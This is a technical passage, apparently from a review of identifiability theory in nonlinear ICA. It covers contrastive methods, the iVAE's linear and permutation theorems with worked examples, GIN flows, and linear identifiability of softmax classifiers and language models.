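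This is evidence that the features are useful, but it doesn't test whether they match individual sources, since nobody knows the true sources of a brain recording. It doesn't test the ICA step either. Hyvärinen and Morioka note that whitening alone would have given the same accuracy, because ICA after whitening only rotates the features, and rotation doesn't affect this classification. Many other uses of learned features are also unaffected by rotation, so success at them may require only linear equivalence.

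### From time segments to any auxiliary variable

TCL needs sources whose distributions change over time. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2017) covers sources whose distributions stay the same but whose successive values depend on each other. Its method, permutation-contrastive learning, trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of successive observations from pairs in which the second observation comes from a random time. If the dependence over time is sufficiently strong and non-Gaussian, the method recovers the sources up to their order and a monotonic transformation of each, even if they all have the same distribution.

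*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) combined the two approaches. The sources can depend on any auxiliary variable u, such as the time, the previous observation or a class label, as long as they are independent given u. The classifier distinguishes true pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled values of u. However, u can't be chosen completely freely, because computing it from x can make the sources dependent given u.

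Their main theorem identifies the sources up to a reordering and an invertible transformation of each component, with no linear map remaining. Its condition is demanding: at every point, the slopes and curvatures of the n sources' log densities, 2n numbers in total, must change in 2n independent directions across 2n + 1 values of u. An exponential family with one statistic per source can't meet this condition. When u changes, the slope for source i changes by a multiple of T′(zᵢ) and the curvature by the same multiple of T″(zᵢ). The two therefore change in a fixed proportion at each point, which allows at most n independent directions.

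Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem for exponential families, in which the linear map remains undetermined. TCL's theory did not settle whether this ambiguity came from the model or only from the algorithm. The new theorem has the same ambiguity, although its method uses a different classifier. In simulations with five sources, the new method performed about as well as TCL.

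### The identifiable variational autoencoder

These classifiers recover features but can't generate new data. Khemakhem and colleagues later found that they can also classify segments well without unmixing the sources if the segments are very easy to tell apart. Their method, the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), instead fits a complete model of the data. An observation is x = f(z) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the latents z, and there may be fewer latents than measurements. Given u, the n latents are independent, and each has an exponential-family density with k statistics, so the stacked vectors T(z) and λ(u) have nk entries each.

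A neural network or a lookup table supplies λ(u), and the encoder receives u along with x. Training otherwise works as in an ordinary variational autoencoder, maximizing a lower bound on log p(x | u). With unlimited data, this recovers the true parameters up to the ambiguity in the theorem if training finds the maximum and the encoder can represent the exact distribution of the latents given x and u.

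Li, Hooi and Lee (2019) argued in *Identifying Through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations* that the encoder is unlikely to meet this last requirement in practice. They replaced the autoencoder with a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose likelihood can be computed exactly. Their model needs as many latents as measurements and has no noise, but it relies on the same identifiability theorem. The theorem concerns the model's distributions, so it applies to any method that fits them perfectly.

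Theorem 1 of Khemakhem and colleagues shows that two iVAE models with the same distribution p(x | u) for every u are linearly equivalent. The proof first removes the noise, then compares the two models' log densities across conditions.

### Removing the noise

For a given u, the observation is the sum of two independent variables, f(z) and ε. Its characteristic function, the Fourier transform of its density, is therefore a product. Let χ(ω) be the characteristic function of the noise, which is the same in both models. If the models give the same distribution of x, then

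E[exp(iω·f(z)) | u] χ(ω) = E[exp(iω·f̂(ẑ)) | u] χ(ω).

The theorem assumes that χ is nonzero almost everywhere, so we can divide by it there. The resulting equality extends to the remaining points by continuity, so f(z) and f̂(ẑ) have the same distribution for every u.

Gaussian noise meets the assumption because its characteristic function, exp(−σ²|ω|²/2), is never zero. One-dimensional noise with density (1 − cos ε)/(πε²) violates it, since its characteristic function is zero whenever |ω| > 1. This noise erases all detail at frequencies above 1 in the distribution of f(z), so two different noiseless distributions could give the same data distribution. The theorem also assumes that the noise distribution is known. According to the 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues, Hälvä and colleagues showed in 2021 that the noise distribution is also identifiable under quite general conditions.

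### Subtracting a reference condition

From here on, x is a noiseless observation. The theorem assumes that the decoder is injective, meaning that different latents give different observations, so we can write z = f⁻¹(x) and ẑ = f̂⁻¹(x). The scene with the tree, the robot and the ball would violate this assumption if the ball could disappear behind the tree, because several positions of the ball would give the same image. Discrete observations violate it too, since a continuous range of latents cannot map injectively to finitely many values. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published paper that their result covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

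Taking logarithms of the two noiseless densities and setting them equal gives

g(x) + T(z)·λ(u) − ψ(u) = ĝ(x) + T̂(ẑ)·λ̂(u) − ψ̂(u).

Here g(x) is the sum of the terms that depend on x but not on u, namely the logarithms of the base measures and the volume term from the decoder. When there are more measurements than latents, the noiseless observations form a curved n-dimensional surface and the decoder's Jacobian is not square, so the product of its singular values replaces the determinant.

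Now choose a reference condition u₀ and subtract its equation from the equation for another condition u. Both g(x) and ĝ(x) disappear:

T(z)·(λ(u) − λ(u₀)) = T̂(ẑ)·(λ̂(u) − λ̂(u₀)) + d(u),

where d(u) is made up only of normalizing constants. The decoders and the base measures may differ between the two models in any way, because neither appears in this equation except through z and ẑ.

We need nk such equations, one for each entry of T(z). Let Λ be the square matrix whose columns are λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀), and let Λ̂ be the corresponding matrix for the second model. Stacking the equations gives

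ΛᵀT(z) = Λ̂ᵀT̂(ẑ) + d.

The theorem assumes that conditions exist for which Λ is invertible. This is its requirement of sufficient variability. Multiplying by the inverse of Λᵀ then gives

T(z) = L T̂(ẑ) + b, with L = (Λᵀ)⁻¹Λ̂ᵀ and b = (Λᵀ)⁻¹d.

Khemakhem and colleagues omit the transpose on the last matrix in their main proof but include it in an alternative version for a continuous u. That version differentiates with respect to u at a single point instead of subtracting a reference condition.

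The argument also explains the connection with TCL. On noiseless data, the differences log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) depend only on the data distribution, and TCL's classifier estimates them directly. In any iVAE model that fits the data and has an invertible Λ, the statistics T(z) are an affine function of these differences. The differences are the same for any two such models, so an affine map relates their statistics.

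### Why the matrix is invertible

The formula for L doesn't yet prove linear equivalence, because the theorem assumes nothing about Λ̂. Suppose that L were not invertible. Then there would be a non-zero row vector r with rL = 0, and multiplying the last equation by r would give

r·T(z) = r·b for every z.

Some weighted sum of the statistics would therefore be constant. Since each latent can vary while the others stay fixed, some weighted sum of the k statistics of a single latent would also be constant. One of those statistics would then be redundant, so the density could be written with fewer than k.

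The theorem excludes this by also assuming that the statistics are differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent on every set of positive measure. The proof uses a slightly stronger form, in which no non-trivial linear combination of a latent's statistics is constant on such a set. For a Gaussian with changing mean and variance, the statistics are z and z², and az + cz² is constant on an interval only if a = c = 0.

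Khemakhem and colleagues prove that L is invertible by comparing derivatives at k values of each latent. For the Gaussian, the derivatives of the two statistics are (1, 2z), so z = 0 and z = 1 give (1, 0) and (1, 2), which are linearly independent. Since L and Λ are invertible, Λ̂ must be too. A rival model therefore can't fit the data with conditions that vary in fewer directions than the true ones.

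Their assumption excludes two statistics that Hyvärinen and Morioka had suggested for TCL, −max(z, 0) and −max(−z, 0), because each is constant on one side of zero. But if the latent takes values on both sides, no combination of the two is constant over its whole range, and the argument with r still works.

### How many conditions the theorem needs

Each observation has nk unknown statistics. Every condition other than the reference supplies one equation for them, and the reference condition removes g(x) and ĝ(x). The theorem therefore requires nk + 1 conditions. Ten Gaussian latents with changing means and variances have k = 2, so they require 21 conditions. If only their means change, k = 1 and 11 are enough. The 20 Laplacian sources in the TCL simulation have one statistic each, so they also require 21.

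Having enough distinct conditions doesn't guarantee that Λ is invertible. Suppose three Gaussian latents have variance one, and their means in four conditions are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0). There are enough conditions, but Λ isn't invertible because the means differ only in the first coordinate. The second and third latents have a standard Gaussian distribution in every condition. We can rotate each pair (z₂, z₃) around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, as in the earlier example for the standard VAE, without changing the distribution in any condition. The resulting model fits perfectly, but its latents are not a linear function of the true ones.

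The auxiliary variable can be very simple. Khemakhem and colleagues consider two Gaussian latents with mean zero and variances u and u², where u is a positive number. The natural parameter for a variance σ² is −1/(2σ²), so at u = 1, 2 and 3 the pairs of natural parameters are (−1/2, −1/2), (−1/4, −1/8) and (−1/6, −1/18). Subtracting the first pair from the others leaves (1/4, 3/8) and (1/3, 4/9). These two differences are not proportional, so Λ is invertible, and three values of u are enough. If the natural parameters are drawn independently from continuous distributions, nk + 1 conditions give an invertible matrix with probability one.

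### Three conditions and a rotated rival

A small example shows both what the theorem determines and what it leaves open. Take two independent Gaussian latents with variance one and let their means be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2) in three conditions. Since only the means change, T(z) = z and λ(u) is the vector of means. With n = 2 and k = 1, three conditions are exactly enough. Using the first as the reference, we get

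Λ = [1 1; 0 2],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Its determinant is 2, so the variability condition holds.

The rival model rotates the latents by 45 degrees,

ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,

and its decoder undoes the rotation before applying f. Its latents are again independent Gaussians with variance one in every condition. Their means are (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 2.12), so the rival is a valid iVAE model that fits the data perfectly. Its matrix of differences is

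Λ̂ = (1/√2)[1 −1; 1 3].

The inverse of Λᵀ is [1 0; −1/2 1/2], and the theorem's formula gives

L = (Λᵀ)⁻¹Λ̂ᵀ = [1 0; −1/2 1/2] × (1/√2)[1 1; −1 3] = (1/√2)[1 1; −1 1].

Written out, this is z₁ = (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2 and z₂ = (ẑ₂ − ẑ₁)/√2, the rotation that takes the rival's latents back to the true ones. The shift b is zero because the normalizing constants depend only on the lengths of the mean vectors, which a rotation doesn't change. Without the final transpose, the formula would give (1/√2)[1 −1; 0 2], which would wrongly make z₂ equal to 1.41ẑ₂.

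We can check the result on a single observation whose latents are (2, 0) in the true model and (1.41, 1.41) in the rival. In both models, the log density of this observation is 1.5 higher in the second condition than in the first, and 0.5 lower in the third than in the first. Adding back the normalizing constants, 0.5 and 2.5, gives 2 for each difference. In the true model, these two values equal z₁ and z₁ + 2z₂, so z = (2, 0). In the rival model, they equal (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2 and (3ẑ₂ − ẑ₁)/√2, so ẑ = (1.41, 1.41). Both solutions are correct for their own model's equations, and the data don't favor either one.

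More conditions wouldn't help, since a rival model can rotate any number of mean vectors. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when the latents are Gaussian and only their means change, no analysis of p(x | u) can reduce L to a permutation. The linear ambiguity therefore comes from the model, not from the method used to fit it.

Linear ICA could still find the axes here under the extra assumption that the two means vary independently across conditions and are not Gaussian. The true latents are then independent and non-Gaussian over the pooled data, while the rotated ones are dependent. The three conditions above don't satisfy this assumption if they are equally common, because the true means then have a covariance of 2/9. The iVAE makes no such assumption, and its Theorems 2 and 3 identify the axes from the shape of the priors instead.

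## From a linear map to a permutation by the shape of the priors (2020)

Changes in the latents' variances can rule out a rotation that changes in their means leave open. Suppose that two independent Gaussian latents with mean zero have variances (1, 1) in one condition and (1, 4) in another, and that a rival model rotates them by 45 degrees, as in the last example. In the first condition, the rotated latents are still independent with variance one. In the second, each has variance (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The iVAE's prior makes the latents independent in every condition, so it cannot produce this covariance, which rules out the rotated model. A rotation by angle t gives a covariance of −1.5 sin 2t, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. Those rotations just swap the axes or flip their signs.

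Linear ICA fails on Gaussian latents because whitened Gaussian data contain no information about the rotation angle. Here the second condition provides that information, although both latents are Gaussian in every condition. If both variances grew by the same factor, say from (1, 1) to (4, 4), the rotation would remain undetermined. No number of conditions that scale both variances equally can make the matrix Λ of the linear step invertible.

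Khemakhem and colleagues prove two theorems that strengthen the linear equivalence T(z) = L T̂(ẑ) + b to permutation equivalence. Both add assumptions about the statistics T and the smoothness of the decoder, but neither needs more distinct values of the auxiliary variable than the linear step does.

### Two or more statistics per latent

Theorem 2 covers latents with k ≥ 2 statistics each. As *I Don't Need u* (2021) restates it, the theorem also assumes twice-differentiable statistics and a decoder with all second-order cross-derivatives, meaning derivatives taken first in one latent and then in another.

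The proof treats the rival's latents as functions of the true ones, ẑ = v(z). Choose two different true latents, z_s and z_t, and differentiate the linear relation once in each. Every entry of T(z) depends on a single latent, so the left-hand side becomes zero. Since L is invertible, the second derivative of every entry of T̂(v(z)) must then be zero as well. For the learned latent ẑᵢ and its statistic T̂ⱼ, the chain rule gives

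T̂ⱼ″(ẑᵢ) P + T̂ⱼ′(ẑᵢ) C = 0,

with P = (∂ẑᵢ/∂z_s)(∂ẑᵢ/∂z_t) and C = ∂²ẑᵢ/∂z_s∂z_t.

Each of the k statistics gives one such equation, with the same P and C in all of them. For a Gaussian with changing mean and variance, the statistic ẑᵢ gives C = 0, and ẑᵢ² gives 2P + 2ẑᵢC = 0, so P = 0 too.

For other families, Khemakhem and colleagues use a rank lemma to show that the pairs (T̂ⱼ′, T̂ⱼ″) span two dimensions at almost every point, so P and C must both be zero. If the pairs for two statistics were proportional throughout an interval, then T̂₁′T̂₂″ = T̂₂′T̂₁″, so the ratio T̂₂′/T̂₁′ would have a derivative of zero wherever T̂₁′ is not zero. One statistic would then be a multiple of the other plus a constant. The linear step already assumes that the statistics are linearly independent, which excludes this.

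If P is zero for every pair of true latents, each learned latent responds to at most one true latent at each point. Because the Jacobian of v is invertible, each learned latent must respond to exactly one, and different learned latents must respond to different true ones. ẑ₁ also cannot respond to z₁ in one region and z₂ in another, because by continuity both derivatives would be zero where the regions meet, and the Jacobian would not be invertible there.

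So v acts componentwise, apart from a reordering. The statistics of zᵢ depend on a single learned latent, and every block of L that connects them to any other learned latent must be zero, which makes L a block permutation.

With k = 2, the theorem requires 2n + 1 conditions, the same number as the 2018 theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner. A Gaussian with changing mean and variance satisfies the requirements of both theorems. Families with a single statistic, which the 2018 theorem excludes, need a different argument.

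### A single statistic with a turning point

When k = 1, there is only one equation for the two unknowns P and C, so they no longer have to be zero. Theorem 3 instead assumes that the statistic is not monotonic, meaning that it rises in some places and falls in others, and that the decoder's partial derivatives are continuous.

Suppose there are two latents with T(z) = z², and a rival model satisfies z₁² = ẑ₁² + ẑ₂². In the true model, the points with z₁ = 0 form a line, along which z₂ varies. In the rival, z₁ is zero only at ẑ = (0, 0). An invertible map can't send a line to a single point, so the rival is impossible. The same argument works for |z|, the Laplacian's statistic. It doesn't work for T(z) = z, because z₁ = ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ is also zero along a line in the rival's latent space.

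The general argument differentiates row i of the linear relation with respect to ẑⱼ:

T′(zᵢ) ∂zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ = Lᵢⱼ T̂′(ẑⱼ).

Let c be a turning point of T, so that T′(c) = 0. The points with zᵢ = c form an (n − 1)-dimensional surface in the rival's latent space. On this surface the left-hand side is zero, so T̂′(ẑⱼ) must be zero for every j with a non-zero Lᵢⱼ. If the zeros of T̂′ are isolated, each such ẑⱼ is constant on the surface. At most one coordinate can be constant on an (n − 1)-dimensional surface, so row i of L has at most one non-zero entry. Since L is invertible, it has exactly one.

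The three segments with variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4), which defeated the ICA step of time-contrastive learning, satisfy Theorem 3.

### Gaussians whose means alone change

A Gaussian latent with a fixed variance and a changing mean has the single statistic T(z) = z, which is monotonic, so neither theorem applies. No better proof could close this gap. Let the latents have variance one and the vector of means μ(u), and let Q be any orthogonal matrix. The rival's latents are ẑ = Qz, and its decoder applies Qᵀ before f. Orthogonal matrices preserve distances, so

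|z − μ(u)|² = |ẑ − Qμ(u)|².

The density of z depends only on this distance, so in every condition the rival's latents are independent Gaussians with variance one and means Qμ(u). The network or table that supplies the means can represent Qμ(u) as easily as μ(u). Both models therefore give the same p(x | u) for every u, whatever the number of conditions.

This is Proposition 1 in the current version of the paper by Khemakhem and colleagues, and Lachapelle and colleagues cite it as Proposition 3. Fixing the variances at one reduces the ambiguity from any invertible linear map to rotations and reflections, because any other invertible matrix would change the variances or correlate the latents.

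Listing z² as a second statistic doesn't help if the variance is fixed. Its natural parameter, −1/(2σ²), is then the same in every condition, so Λ has a row of zeros and even the linear step fails. The variances have to change in enough independent directions. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) calls this implausible for the scene with the tree, the robot and the ball, where the next positions follow almost deterministically from the current positions and the command. A command may shift the robot's expected position a lot but hardly change the uncertainty around it. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore use sparse dependence to find the axes in this case.

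Even with a monotonic statistic, the shape of the priors can sometimes rule out rotations. Suppose the latents are positive and have exponential distributions with changing rates, so that T(z) = z again. The linear step gives z = Lẑ + b, and this map must carry the region where all the ẑᵢ are positive exactly onto the region where all the zᵢ are positive. Only a reordering with positive rescaling does this, so the boundary at zero identifies the axes. Gaussian latents range over the whole line and have no such boundary.

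### What the permutation leaves open

After the permutation step, each true latent zᵢ corresponds to one ẑⱼ, and their statistics satisfy T(zᵢ) = LᵢT̂(ẑⱼ) + bᵢ. How closely the latents themselves are related depends on the family of priors. If T(z) = z² in both models, then zᵢ² = aẑⱼ² + b. Both squares have a minimum of zero, so b = 0 and zᵢ = ±√a ẑⱼ. The sign is the same everywhere because v is continuous and invertible, so each latent is determined up to its scale and a single choice of sign.

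For a Gaussian with changing mean and variance, Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, obtain the result by algebra, without differentiating v. The linear relation makes zᵢ a sum of terms aⱼẑⱼ + cⱼẑⱼ² plus a constant, and it makes zᵢ² a sum of the same kind. Squaring the first sum gives fourth-power terms cⱼ²ẑⱼ⁴, which the second sum doesn't contain, so every cⱼ is zero, as with a single pair of latents. Squaring also gives products 2aⱼaₗẑⱼẑₗ of different latents, which the second sum doesn't contain either, so at most one aⱼ is non-zero. This leaves zᵢ = aẑⱼ + c, where c is the constant, so zᵢ and ẑⱼ differ only in unit and zero point.

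Sorrenson and colleagues extend this calculation to other families with two statistics. The table adds the Gaussian with changing variance and covers only the case where both models use the same family.

| Prior of each latent | Statistics | Relation between paired latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean zero, changing variance | z² | z = aẑ |
| Gaussian, changing mean and variance | z, z² | z = aẑ + c |
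| Lognormal | log z, (log z)² | log z = a log ẑ + c |
| Gamma | log z, z | z = aẑ |
| Beta | log z, log(1 − z) | z = ẑ or z = 1 − ẑ |

In the lognormal case, the relation is a power law, z = eᶜẑᵃ. For the inverse Gaussian distribution, whose statistics are z and 1/z, Sorrenson and colleagues list both z = aẑ and z = a/ẑ. The reciprocal satisfies the linear relation between the statistics, but the base measure excludes it when both models have inverse Gaussian priors, because the reciprocal of an inverse Gaussian variable is not inverse Gaussian.

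If the family is unknown, much more remains undetermined. For example, if a model with Gaussian latents of changing mean and variance fits perfectly, so does one with lognormal latents ẑ = exp(z) and a decoder that takes logarithms first. More generally, applying any smooth, strictly monotonic function to each latent leaves the fit unchanged if the decoder, statistics and base measure are adjusted to match. The theorems still guarantee that the latents are not mixed with one another, but they no longer determine the scale along each axis, even up to a constant factor.

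### Redundant statistics and discrete observations

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the iVAE proof to priors whose latents may depend on one another given u. It keeps the proof's linear and permutation parts but drops the assumption that the statistics are linearly independent. A permutation theorem still has to exclude redundant statistics somehow. Otherwise we could describe the Gaussian with a changing mean by the duplicated statistics (z, z) and natural parameters (λ₁, λ₂), where the mean is λ₁ + λ₂. The two parameters can vary independently, so Λ can be invertible, and k is nominally 2. But the distributions are the same as before, so the rotation is still unresolved.

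The corrigendum to the iVAE paper concerns only discrete observations and leaves the theorems for continuous data intact. The abstract of the corrected version still lists discrete observations among the results, which may mislead readers. The problem is more than an error in the proof, because discrete observations contain less information about f(z). When the noise is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines that of f(z), as the first part of the linear step shows. But if x is a black-and-white pixel and f(z) is its probability of being white, a decoder that always gives 0.5 produces the same data as one that gives 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half.

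Adding more pixels doesn't remove the problem. An image of d such pixels has 2ᵈ possible values, so with finitely many conditions the data distribution is a finite list of probabilities. That list can't determine a decoder that can be any smooth function, even up to a permutation and a few constants, because such a decoder has infinitely many degrees of freedom.

### Tests on simulated latents

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated recordings with five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each. They drew the parameters of the priors at random for each segment, mixed the latents with a neural network, added a little noise and gave the model the segment number as u. The theorem requires 11 segments when each latent has two statistics, so 40 are more than enough. The iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and the β-VAE did not recover the latents.

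The high score is good evidence for the permutation step, because five latents spread evenly over all coordinates would score only about 0.45. It doesn't prove exact recovery, because two latents rotated by 18 degrees also have an MCC of 0.95. The ordinary VAE and the β-VAE are not given the segment number, so their failure supports using an auxiliary variable but doesn't show that the iVAE is the best way to use one.

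Lachapelle and colleagues compared the iVAE with their own method in simulations where actions changed only the means of the latents. These simulations therefore fall under the Gaussian exception, which predicts the low MCC of most earlier methods there.

Both sets of simulations supplied the correct auxiliary variable, which may not be available for a real recording. Hälvä and Hyvärinen (2020), in *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA*, argue that the usual remedy, cutting a recording into equal segments, is inaccurate and wasteful when the data source switches back and forth between a few states. Their model keeps the exponential-family priors but infers the current state from the recording.

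### A flow that separates latents from noise

The iVAE's theorems also assume the number of latents is known. Sorrenson and colleagues removed this assumption for Gaussian latents with changing means and variances. They used a normalizing flow, which has as many latents as measurements, and training determined how many of those latents carried information about the condition. If a learned latent has the same distribution in every condition, its terms cancel when we subtract the reference condition, and it drops out of the linear relation. Each true latent then corresponds to exactly one of the remaining learned latents. "Noise" here means anything whose distribution doesn't depend on the condition. If the slant of handwriting had the same distribution for every digit, it would count as noise when the condition is the digit label, however visible it was.

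Sorrenson and colleagues' network, GIN, preserves volume. It can stretch some directions only by shrinking others, so the standard deviation of a learned latent indicates how much it matters for the data. In one test, they generated two informative latents in five classes, with means between −5 and 5 and variances between 0.5 and 3. They added eight dimensions of weak noise and mixed all ten with another flow. From 100,000 points, GIN recovered the two latents and gave the other eight dimensions very small standard deviations. With 10,000 points, it split one true latent into two, because gaps between the classes kept it from matching the variation in one class to the same variation in another. Too low a learning rate caused similar splits.

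The test used five classes, the number the theorem requires for two latents with two statistics each. Sorrenson and colleagues then repeated it with three classes and got essentially the same result, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The variances (1, 1) and (1, 4) from the start of the section confirm this in a simple case. Theorem 3 requires three conditions, but two are enough here. The log odds between them depend only on z₂², so the turning-point argument recovers z₂ up to scale and sign. The other learned latent must have the same Gaussian distribution at every value of z₂. For a fixed z₂ it is also a monotonic function of z₁, so it can differ from z₁ only in scale and sign. This works because only one latent keeps the same distribution, whereas two such latents could still mix with each other.

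Sorrenson and colleagues also trained GIN on 240,000 images of handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset, with the digit label as the condition. Only 22 latents visibly changed the images. Eight affected the whole digit, including its slant, height and line thickness, with separate latents for the width of the upper and lower halves. The other 14 had local effects. For example, one changed only the lower right stroke of a 2.

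With ten digit classes, the theorem covers at most four latents, so it doesn't guarantee these results. Nobody can compute an MCC for them either, because the true latents of handwriting are unknown. Sorrenson and colleagues take the clear meaning of the 22 latents as a sign that the assumptions hold approximately, although they note that some latents, such as width and slant, remain partly entangled. They also found a crossbar on about 5% of the sevens in the dataset but on none of the sevens they generated, which points to an imperfect fit.

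## Classifiers and language models, where the linear step stands alone (2020 to 2025)

Image classifiers and language models have a narrower task than the generative models of the last two sections. Given an input x, they assign probabilities to a list of possible answers y, such as class labels or next words. They have no prior over latents and no decoder, but their last hidden layer is a representation of the input. For a large family of these models, a perfect fit determines that representation up to an invertible matrix, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, but it does not restrict the matrix to a permutation.

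Models in the family have the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. In this section f is a network that turns an input into M numbers, so it runs in the opposite direction to the decoder f of earlier sections. The function g gives each answer a vector of M numbers. The formula is known as a softmax, and the inner products f(x)·g(y) are the logits.

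In a language model, x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or part of a word), and g is a table with one vector per token. In a classifier, the vectors g(y) are the weights of the final layer. Roeder and colleagues show that GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT belong to the family. So do contrastive methods in which a network must pick the true partner of x from a set of distractors. Word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, does not belong because it applies a further nonlinearity to the inner product.

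### Ratios of probabilities

Suppose two models give the same probability to every answer for every input. For any two answers a and b, the ratio p(a | x)/p(b | x) is then also the same in both. The softmax denominator cancels from this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

Now fix one answer as a reference, choose M others, and let the columns of the matrix L be the differences between their vectors and that of the reference. With L′ as the corresponding matrix for the second model, the M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so

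f′(x) = A f(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

This is the linear step of the iVAE proof with a reference answer in place of a reference condition. It is shorter because there is no noise to remove, and f doesn't have to be injective.

Roeder and colleagues assume that some choice of answers makes both L and L′ invertible, which they call the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 answers, whose vectors must not all lie in a space of fewer than M dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, need the condition for only one of the two models, if its representations f(x) also span all M dimensions. The values of Lᵀf(x) then span all M dimensions, and those of L′ᵀf′(x) could not match them if L′ were singular.

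Language models easily have enough answers. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions. Image classifiers may have too few. ResNet-50, a standard network, has 2,048 dimensions in its last hidden layer, but the usual ImageNet training set has only 1,000 classes. These give at most 999 independent differences, so the class probabilities leave at least 1,049 dimensions of the representation undetermined.

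Roeder and colleagues also state that g′(y) = Bg(y) for some invertible matrix B, which is slightly too strong. Adding the same vector to every g(y) multiplies all the terms of the softmax by a common factor, which cancels, so g is determined only up to a matrix and a shift. They lose the shift in their proof when they delete the first column of a matrix. Nielsen and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the result for differences between the vectors g(y). The representation f cannot be shifted in this way unless the model adds a separate bias to each logit.

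### Three classes in two dimensions

Take M = 2 and three classes, the smallest number that the diversity condition allows. The two models have the following class vectors.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| g′ | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

Suppose that the first model represents an image as f = (2, 3). Its logits are 0, 2 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of 3.5%, 25.9% and 70.5%. To give the same probabilities, the second model needs 2f′₁ = 2 and f′₁ + f′₂ = 3, so f′ = (1, 2). With class 1 as the reference, L is the identity matrix and L′ = [2 1; 0 1]. The formula gives

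A = [1/2 0; −1/2 1],

so f′₁ = f₁/2 and f′₂ = f₂ − f₁/2 for every image.

In the first model, each coordinate is the log odds of one class against class 1. The second coordinate of the other model combines two of these log odds, yet both models make the same predictions on every image. If we remove class 3, only the equation f₁ = 2f′₁ remains. The second coordinate can then be any function of the image, even a nonlinear one, because both remaining classes have a zero in that coordinate.

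### Why the likelihood gives no second step

The example works with any invertible matrix A, because multiplying f by A and g by the inverse transpose of A leaves every logit unchanged:

(Af(x))·((Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y)) = f(x)·g(y).

In the iVAE, the shape of the priors can rule out such a matrix. The softmax family makes no assumption about how f(x) is distributed, so it doesn't rule out any invertible matrix, no matter how many classes there are. Penalizing the squared lengths of f and g during training would still allow rotations and reflections.

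Single coordinates of the last layer therefore have no special meaning under the likelihood. If one coordinate seems to represent a concept such as "striped", another model with the same likelihood can spread that concept over all M coordinates. Moving from linear to permutation equivalence requires a further assumption. *ICE-BeeM* uses the same kind of inner product and obtains features that are unique up to scaling and permutation, but only under additional conditions. Another option is to apply ICA or a sparse dictionary to the trained representation, which requires its own assumptions.

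### Comparing trained networks

The theorem assumes a perfect fit and unlimited data. To see how closely its result holds in real training, Roeder and colleagues compared pairs of networks using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of one network's coordinates that correlate best with linear combinations of the other's. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible matrix relates the two representations. Like R squared, it does not measure how much the coordinates are mixed.

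In a simulation, they drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, arranged 18 classes radially, and added 20 input dimensions of noise. They first trained one network on these classes and used its predictions as the true labels, so the model family was guaranteed to contain the true model. Two new networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starts, reached the maximum mean correlation after about 4,000 training steps.

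A second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A network was given a patch from the top half of an image and had to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half among patches of other images. The representations had 64 dimensions. The correlation between independently trained networks rose during training, and it also rose with the amount of data and the size of the network, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units.

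Finally, they compared four published versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They kept only the leading 16 to 768 principal components, because many directions in a large representation contain mostly noise, which can produce spurious correlations. On average over all pairs of models, the correlation was stronger at the last layer than at any of the three earlier layers they examined. The theorem does not cover those earlier layers.

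The first two experiments show the trends we would expect from the theorem as training approaches a perfect fit. The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence because the four models differ in size and predict different probabilities, and their representations have different numbers of dimensions, whereas the theorem requires the same number, M. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) also shows that similar predictions don't guarantee similar representations, by constructing models that predict nearly the same probabilities but whose representations are far from linearly related.

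### Language models with different numbers of dimensions

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. A model's logits, minus the logit of a reference token, form a table with a row for every text and a column for every token. The next-token probabilities determine this table, and each model computes its entries as inner products between two sets of vectors. Marconato and colleagues call the number of dimensions that these products actually use the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank of the table, so models that make the same predictions have the same effective complexity.

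We could add a third coordinate h(x) to the first model of the three-class example and give all three classes a zero there. The predictions stay the same whatever h is, and the effective complexity is still 2. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when one invertible linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect the inner products, and another relates the corresponding parts of their token vectors. The remaining parts can differ in any way. If both models have the same dimension and one satisfies the diversity condition, there are no remaining parts, and the theorem reduces to the result of Roeder and colleagues.

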